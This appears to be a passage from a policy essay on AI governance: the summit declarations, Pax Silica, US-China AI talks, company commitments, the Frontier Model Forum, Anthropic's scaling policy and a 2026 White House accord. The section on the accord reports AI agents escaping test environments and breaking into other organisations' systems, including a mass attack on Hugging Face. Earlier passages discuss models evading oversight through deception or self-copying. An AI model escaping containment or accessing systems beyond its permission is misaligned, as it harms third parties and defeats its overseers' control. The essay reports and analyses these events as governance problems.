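Six months later in Seoul, governments were much more specific. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the leaders' general declaration and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help a non-state actor make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without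 permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

The ministers could reaffirm binding law on weapons, and they named the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, human rights law and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The resolution, adopted in 2004, legally obliges every state to prohibit private groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction and to control the related materials. Its drafters had substances, equipment and technical designs in mind, so it isn't clear that the resolution requires a government to control a chatbot that gives useful advice on nerve agents. Still, it is a much better starting point than the general duty of due diligence, because it binds all states and specifically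 addresses the acquisition of these weapons by private groups.

The next paragraph covers models that evade human control, which is the danger most specific to frontier AI of those the governments discussed in Seoul. The ministers named no law there, since they had no treaty to cite. They noted the need for more data and for working with developers on safeguards.

The signatories never produced the promised thresholds. The Paris statement praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, but it contained no shared definition of a severe risk. The signatories had not broken their word, because they had stated only an ambition to develop proposals, which is very hard to breach. Only companies published thresholds, under separate pledges they had made in Seoul.

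### Did a longer list of signatories weaken the text?

The declarations became vaguer between Bletchley and New Delhi as the number of signatories roughly tripled. MeriTalk, quoting the New Delhi Declaration, reports that its signatories stressed "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The declaration's other pillars include wider access to AI, jobs and training, science, and energy efficiency. One would expect the text to become vaguer if every signatory must agree and each new one can object to something.

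But the number of signatories explains less than it seems to. The ministers in Seoul wrote the most detailed text of the series, though they were almost as numerous as the governments at Bletchley. China had accepted the phrase about catastrophic harm in 2023. The Paris statement, with about 60 signatories, was already vague, yet the United States and Britain still refused to sign it. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security, so excessive strictness was hardly its objection.

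A change of government in Washington probably mattered more. At the Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that he favoured regulating AI sector by sector. MeriTalk notes that the declaration's approach aligned with the administration's positions, and this time the United States signed. Like the American edits at Ilulissat, this is more consistent with a powerful, reluctant member limiting the text than with many small ones diluting it. But India, the host, also wanted a summit about access to AI and its benefits, and the two influences are hard to separate.

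Unlike the Ilulissat Declaration, none of these declarations rejects a new legal regime. They also don't seem to have drawn support away from the Council of Europe's treaty, which the United States signed less than four months after Seoul. Binding rules on frontier models have instead come from domestic and European law.

### What Bletchley left behind

Bletchley's most durable results were institutions. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models, and the United States announced one the same week. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and at the Seoul summit ten governments and the EU agreed to connect these bodies. Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and the first full version followed in January 2025.

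The declaration itself may not have caused much of this. The British prime minister had announced his institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of an existing task force. The summit probably helped by giving governments a deadline for having something to show. The scientific report depended more clearly on Bletchley, because it needed many countries to nominate experts and accept a single chair.

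The American institute survived the change of administration under another name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release. It had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. But Trump's executive order of June 2026 gave other agencies the leading role in a new scheme under which developers may give the government access to the most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement. A public body with staff and a budget has thus outlasted the political climate in which it was created, though companies still decide whether to give it access to their models.

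### Pax Silica: a club for the AI supply chain

As the summits grew, the United States launched a smaller group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Early reports differed on who had signed. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* counted the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the signatories. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists only Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. ITIF's list seems right, because Qatar and the Emirates joined later as the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, was still outside the group when Science|Business published *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*.

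The *Pax Silica Declaration* barely addresses the dangers of AI. Its signatories encourage partnership on everything from minerals to frontier models, and promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. That makes Pax Silica a club with a benefit it can withhold from outsiders, but members don't have to restrain their own AI development to get it. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a signal to the rest of the world, with no new chip policy.

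The declaration's wording has changed since the launch. In the version NE Global printed, the signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies" and to protect technology from "countries or entities of concern", a clear reference to China. An undated copy on a Lithuanian government website has "excessive" instead of "coercive" and omits both the reference to countries of concern and a sentence crediting Trump's call for a new economic diplomacy. Members quoted the milder wording as the declaration's text when they signed a further document in November 2026, so it has probably replaced the original.

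If so, somebody got the United States to soften a founding text, which no later entrant managed with the Artemis Accords. The European Union is an obvious candidate, because many of its governments want both American chips and good relations with China, but there is no direct evidence. The EU found it hard to decide whether to join. Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission* (2026) reports that in late March France was ready to vote against letting the Commission negotiate even a non-binding instrument for joining, and the other member states had to wait. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature three months later.

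The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes the arguments for and against that decision. Supporters wanted to shape the rules from inside because Europe doesn't make enough advanced chips. Critics thought the EU was giving up autonomy to join a group that Washington had created and leads. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in the same month, as did Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama. ITIF counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

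Many signatories wanted reassurance about access after the American government held up the release of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, according to policy specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise. A country in that position may join because it fears being cut off. In June, 35 countries also signed a statement on AI policy under the same initiative. They committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A group formed around chips can therefore also build support for weaker rules on AI itself.

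The founding members have continued to lead. On 15 November 2026, the original seven signed the San Francisco Declaration with Qatar, the Emirates and India at an event called the Founders Retreat. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the declaration. The ten participants defined which technologies and infrastructure need protection and resolved to set up working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks". Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The ten did not all use the same terms, and a footnote clarifies that for some participants "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, means artificial intelligence.

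### The G7 at Évian

The Group of Seven, a forum of rich democracies, might have been a natural place for a stricter text. All seven members had signed at Seoul, and in 2023 they had written a voluntary code of conduct for developers, known as the Hiroshima process. France invited executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others to lunch with the leaders at Évian in June 2026.

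The leaders adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues describe commitments on children, including design that is safe from the outset, age-appropriate chatbots, and joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse. The leaders also discussed sharing information about incidents. They did not mention the Hiroshima process in their texts, although officials had updated its reporting framework only weeks before. This small group of allies agreed on protecting children, where none of them wanted weaker rules than the others. Although people who build frontier models attended the meeting, the leaders made no comparable promise about severe risks from those models.

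### The United States and China

The United States and China began more formal talks on AI in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported exchanges during trade consultations, and a few days later Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met at the White House. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House said both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

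The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plan most fully on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They would use the direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also warned against overestimating how far the two countries' interests coincide.

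Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their accounts of the meeting only partly match. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency report carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that they were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated.

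Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more definite. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which actions count as major or how anyone would monitor the promise.

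There seems to be no agreed public text. That makes the arrangement weaker than the Ilulissat Declaration, because other governments could quote what the five states had written. Only one side's treasury secretary has described the promise, so it would be hard to accuse either president of breaking it. The informality may have made the conversation possible, since Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that same week that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, so his November announcement was a change of position, though it may not last.

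Meanwhile, the United States and China have continued to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How the states outside responded

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which countries can join without an invitation. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members and to companies, researchers and campaigners. A panel of 40 scientists presented a report, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence.

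Organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. This weakens the case that universal talks would produce stricter rules on frontier models. Many of the governments excluded from the smaller groups mainly want a share of the technology, and a text they wrote together might resemble the New Delhi declaration more than the Seoul one.

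The Dialogue is also fragile. The United States sent a White House adviser, not a senior official, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Even so, some specialists in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI policy, while others found them abstract.

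China meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica only three weeks before, so it evidently considered the two compatible.

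AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the organisation's founding members, about a third of the group, so some Western specialists' description of it as having few African members is hard to defend. Their other criticisms, that no Western country had signed and that the members had made no clear commitments, were better supported. The number of founding states has since risen to 38, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), and China was the first to ratify. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian government has also accepted the agreement.

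China has used a binding agreement where the United States prefers declarations. But the agreement sets up an organisation to share experience, coordinate national strategies and run joint projects, and no reported provision would require a developer to delay a dangerous model.

### Two powers or wider talks?

According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. This concentration is the best argument for letting the two countries go first. If both agreed to test models before release, most frontier models would be covered. If either refused, a text signed by every other country would cover very few. The specialists who met in July doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as what to do when someone misuses an openly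 published model.

Two rivals also have reason to keep a promise to maintain an incident channel. If a Chinese model escaped and began attacking American banks, officials in Washington could not immediately tell whether the attack was an accident or an act of war. Both governments would want China to explain what had happened. Neither would gain by misleading the other unless it feared that an admission would be used against it later.

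That fear is serious, though. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries already had ways to talk, but China chose not to use one when it was needed. A commitment to hold back a profitable model would be even harder to keep, because each side would have to believe the other was losing just as much time.

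One argument for wider talks is that nobody authorised the members of any club to decide on risks everyone bears. Another is that restraint in two countries cannot contain a model whose weights a developer publishes in a third. Other states also have more leverage than their share of supercomputers suggests. The Netherlands makes machines that are indispensable for producing advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and the EU can exclude a model from a very large market. So far they have used this leverage mostly to secure supplies and hardly at all to ask for safety.

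The argument for starting with the United States and China seems stronger for restraint by frontier developers, since nobody else can supply what the two countries withhold. It is weaker for openly published models, where other governments would also have to act, and for compensation for harm abroad, where other governments would be making the claims. The Arctic coastal states faced a similar division over fishing, but they had a written text to bring to their talks with outsiders. The United States and China would first have to write down what they have agreed.

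## AI developers' voluntary commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, three months before the Bletchley summit, seven American AI companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' capabilities. AI developers have since made further promises to governments and to one another. None of these promises is itself legally binding, but California has enacted a version of one.

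| | White House commitments | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 2023 | July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Founding members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf |
| Later entrants | Eight in September 2023, Apple in July 2024 | Amazon and Meta in May 2024 | Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI in February 2025 |
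| Main promise | Test models, guard them and report on them | Work together on safety and share information on threats | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that remain too dangerous |
| Change in terms for later entrants | A new scope and a new qualification | None known | None known |

### Eight promises to the White House

The Arctic Five had claimed that existing law was enough, whereas the Biden administration said in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it would also pursue legislation. The companies intended their promises to last only until regulations covered much the same issues. They called the promises "consistent with existing laws", but there was little law to reaffirm, since no American statute required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

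The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find weaknesses and check whether they could help make weapons or copy themselves. They also promised to share information on risks, guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would watermark AI-generated images and audio, publish reports on each major model and research risks to society. The eighth promise, to use AI to help address "society's greatest challenges", is so broad that it would be very hard to break.

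The eight companies that joined in September signed a slightly different text. In July, the original seven had limited their model-specific promises to models more powerful than everything already released, including GPT-4. A company behind the frontier could therefore have signed in July and released its next model untested, as long as that model was weaker than GPT-4. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies these promises to any model more powerful than the company's own best one. It also includes the statement that "different AI actors have different responsibilities", which does not appear in the July text in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*.

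The first change closed a loophole, while the second gave companies that joined later, such as Salesforce and Palantir, an argument for doing less. It isn't clear who asked for either change. Still, the text changed when companies joined, whereas the text of the Artemis Accords never changed as signatories were added.

### What the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, giving a point only if the company's own public documents, published by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the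 rest.

The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 points out of 30. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average for this promise as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21 per cent. Rewards for reporting flaws had the next-lowest average, at 34.4 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

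A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the promise on public reporting committed the companies to publishing this kind of evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has good reasons not to describe how. Some of the companies also build few models of their own, so they have fewer weights to protect.

High scores are not very reassuring either. The companies averaged 92.2 per cent on watermarking, but many earned full marks because they make no audio or image models. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum that can share information because they belonged to a consortium set up by the American AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues could not tell whether any of its members share information on risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption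 on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because it is good advertising. The researchers searched for anything done since the beginning of 2023, so some of what they counted may have happened before July.

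The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies 40.7. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 44.6. These two comparisons overlap almost entirely, because the first seven were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7. A small part of the Forum members' lead comes from points they received for belonging to the Forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first signatories' business better, which seems right, since the text was written with companies like theirs in mind.

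### The Frontier Model Forum

In one of their White House commitments, the companies promised to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety practices. The following week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Biden had invited the heads of the same four companies to the White House that May.

The founding members said others could join if they built frontier models, showed a strong commitment to safety and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers had still not joined.

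The Forum publishes technical reports on subjects such as testing models and writing safety frameworks, and helped to set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research. Its founders also gave it the task of organising the sharing of information on risks, but members did not sign an agreement on this until March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining the agreement's scope, which is delicate for competitors subject to antitrust law.

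According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It also covers information about people trying to steal or manipulate models, and about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of this kind, including collections of jailbreaks.

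Members of the Frontier Model Forum will plausibly warn each other about jailbreaks, because a company loses little by warning its competitors and gains when they do the same. A company has more reason to keep quiet about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, because a warning would also reveal how far its research had progressed. A member could also free-ride by reading the others' warnings and giving none.

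Outsiders cannot tell whether this happens. The agreement is not public, so they don't know whether a member must share what it finds, how quickly, or what happens if it doesn't. Members' briefings to governments are also voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) says these may be informal and "shaped by mutual agreement", and asks for clearer legal protections for companies that share.

The Forum is a club with an excludable benefit, since it can keep its warnings from non-members. But the benefit seems too small to attract all the developers who matter. After three years, the Forum still didn't include several whose models could be used to cause the harms its members warn one another about.

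### Sixteen companies in Seoul

The Forum's members are all American, as were nearly all the companies that made promises to the White House. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained commitments from sixteen companies from a wider range of countries, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China.

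The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the strictest promise in any of these arrangements. Each company agrees to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain how it chose them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If it cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

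Each company chooses its own thresholds, however, and decides whether it has crossed them. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with international agreements to which that government is a party. Few such agreements cover frontier AI. The companies also wrote that their approaches to meeting the commitments "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly.

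The Seoul text repeats the eight White House promises in the same order and often in the same words. Seven of the sixteen companies had never made those promises to the White House, so they accepted a list that American companies and officials had written the year before. The main changes narrowed the list slightly. For example, the promise on research into risks to society no longer mentions bias or privacy.

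MLex (2025) reports that four more companies joined in February 2025, raising the number of Chinese signatories to three. The British government added their names three days before the Paris summit, the deadline for all signatories to publish a safety framework. There is no sign that the four tried to change the terms.

### Who met the Paris deadline

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies after the deadline and found that six had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had not. Mistral, Meta and xAI were among those that fell short. Its tracker relied on the group's own judgment of what the text required and mostly assessed published frameworks, so it shares some limits with the study by Wang and colleagues.

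Even full compliance with the Seoul commitments would not show that they had changed anything, because three of the companies already had safety frameworks before the summit. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites one the company published in December 2023, five months before the summit, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before.

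The deadline seems to have influenced companies that had no framework yet. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published one in the week or so before the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. They may have planned to publish anyway, but they probably would not all have chosen the same week. This is fairly good evidence that a voluntary promise can change what companies do if it includes a specific task and a date. But publishing a document is easy, and it is little indication of whether a company would hold back a profitable model.

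By early 2026 twelve companies had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a British research organisation. At least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories therefore had none.

There is less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks. The post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, written soon after the summit, complained that people paid almost no attention to compliance and only noticed which companies had a plan. Four major developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute access.

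### How the promises influenced law

California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contain similar requirements.

Anthropic (2026) claims that its own policy and others like it "helped to inform" all three. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent sources support the claim. Williams and Freund call the companies' frameworks a foundation for these rules. Voluntary commitments clearly influenced SB 53, a binding law in which California's legislators wrote that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice, and that mandatory reporting was necessary because not all of them reported well enough.

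The Forum's influence is harder to establish. In 2023 it defined frontier models as those that can perform a wide variety of tasks and exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The Seoul text has a very similar definition, but a model only has to match the most advanced ones. The British government may have taken the wording from the Forum, or both may have taken it from researchers already using the term. California adopted the word "frontier" but defined it by the amount of computing used in training. The American standards agency, NIST, hosts the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* on its website, which shows that the agency is aware of the Forum's definitions but not that it has adopted them.

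Influence also runs from law to companies. OpenAI wrote its governance framework around risks "as defined under California's AI act", according to CIO Dive.

Voluntary promises can delay laws as well as inspire them. In May 2024 Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to encourage developers to work with expert federal agencies and to align itself with American and European standards (OpenAI, 2025). It warned that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. California still passed SB 53 the next month.

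The law still lets companies set their own thresholds and change their frameworks, provided they publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Seoul signatories had voluntarily made much the same commitments.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge.

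Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

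Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This reasoning fits a weakest-link risk better than it fits a race between developers, because a pause by one developer might still slow a race a little. It also relies on the assumption that Anthropic would use its place at the frontier better than its competitors would, but they presumably believe the same about themselves.

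Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use its example to weaken their own policies. Some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe that the pledge was firmer than it was. Since 2024 the policy had contained a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund add that if the problem is collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

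They nevertheless came to see the new policy more favourably, because they think an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic did not remove any existing safeguards. It also promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally. But it mostly assesses itself, and it must get an outside review of these reports only in narrow circumstances.

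Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic will delay a model in two cases. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both promises apply only to models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If a careless competitor also has such a model, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause, even though the temptation to continue would be greatest in that case.

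Anthropic's board can rewrite the policy again after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its public mission. The company has published nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one in April that gave the trust the power to approve outside reviewers, while others weakened it. On 14 May 2025, the company dropped protection against sophisticated insiders from the requirements for its next security level, which it introduced later that month. It said that the risks in question did not require such protection, which may be true, but a company that sets its own requirements can always loosen them just before they apply.

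Anthropic probably did not break its Seoul commitments in February 2026. It had promised not to develop or deploy models that remained too dangerous, but the same text lets companies change their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained at length. The strictest Seoul promise therefore lasts only as long as each company wants it to. SB 53 doesn't change this much, because Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document and can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing that document.

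### Earlier cases of scientists and companies restraining themselves

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium atoms might make a bomb possible, and he asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results secret. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused, which was enough to defeat the attempt. In April the group published evidence that a chain reaction could work, which helped to alert scientists in Germany and elsewhere. American physicists organised effective secrecy the following year, when the war had made the danger plain.

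Biologists did better in the 1970s. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers seem to have observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of such research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

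The biologists at Asilomar, a meeting often cited as a model for AI, had important advantages. The pause lasted only months, few companies yet had money at stake, and a scientist who broke the later rules could lose funding. The organisers also kept the agenda narrow by leaving out biological weapons and most ethical questions. AI developers, by contrast, depend on investors who expect them to release models, and no single funder could impose rules on all of them.

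The chemical industry is a closer comparison. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a programme of safety principles called Responsible Care. For years it had no outside inspections and no real penalties. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, and found that members were improving more slowly. Companies with poor records had apparently joined to improve their reputations. King and Lenox could do this because American law required chemical plants to report their emissions. Researchers have no comparable data on AI developers, so Wang and colleagues had to score what companies chose to publish.

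The American nuclear industry was more successful at regulating itself. Within a year of the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect and grade every plant. The grades are confidential, but the heads of the other companies learn them, and a plant's grade affects its insurance premiums. In 1987 the government regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressured the board of the company that ran the plant, and the company's top executives left.

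The nuclear companies had a strong reason to police one another, because another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants. They also knew the regulator could shut a plant if the institute failed. The Frontier Model Forum's members share some of that interest, since a disaster caused by one of them could bring strict rules for all of them. But the Forum doesn't inspect or grade its members, and no American regulator can stop a developer from releasing a model the way the nuclear regulator could close Peach Bottom.

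## The White House Accord of 2026: six companies agree to audits without legal force

In mid-2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' computer systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems, and says Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, later reported that about 700 agents had taken part. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned publicly about the dangers. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development until safeguards catch up. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge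 Mocked*, Amodei thought the most effective way to do this was to regulate all American frontier developers and place permanent outside evaluators inside them. Sam Altman agreed and promised such evaluators at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that "Dario is right". But when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, they agreed to neither a slowdown nor regulation.

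### One page of text

President Trump signed the Accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. The Accord is neither a statute nor an executive order, so his signature does not give it legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

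Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg had the idea while talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. He sent a draft round before the executives met Trump for lunch on 29 September, and Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

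The companies agreed that each developer of frontier models should have "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the wording.

| Layer | What the company should do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking | How good the controls must be |
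| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether the team answers to the people building the model |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see and how they test |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems are fixed | How soon, and whether a release must wait |

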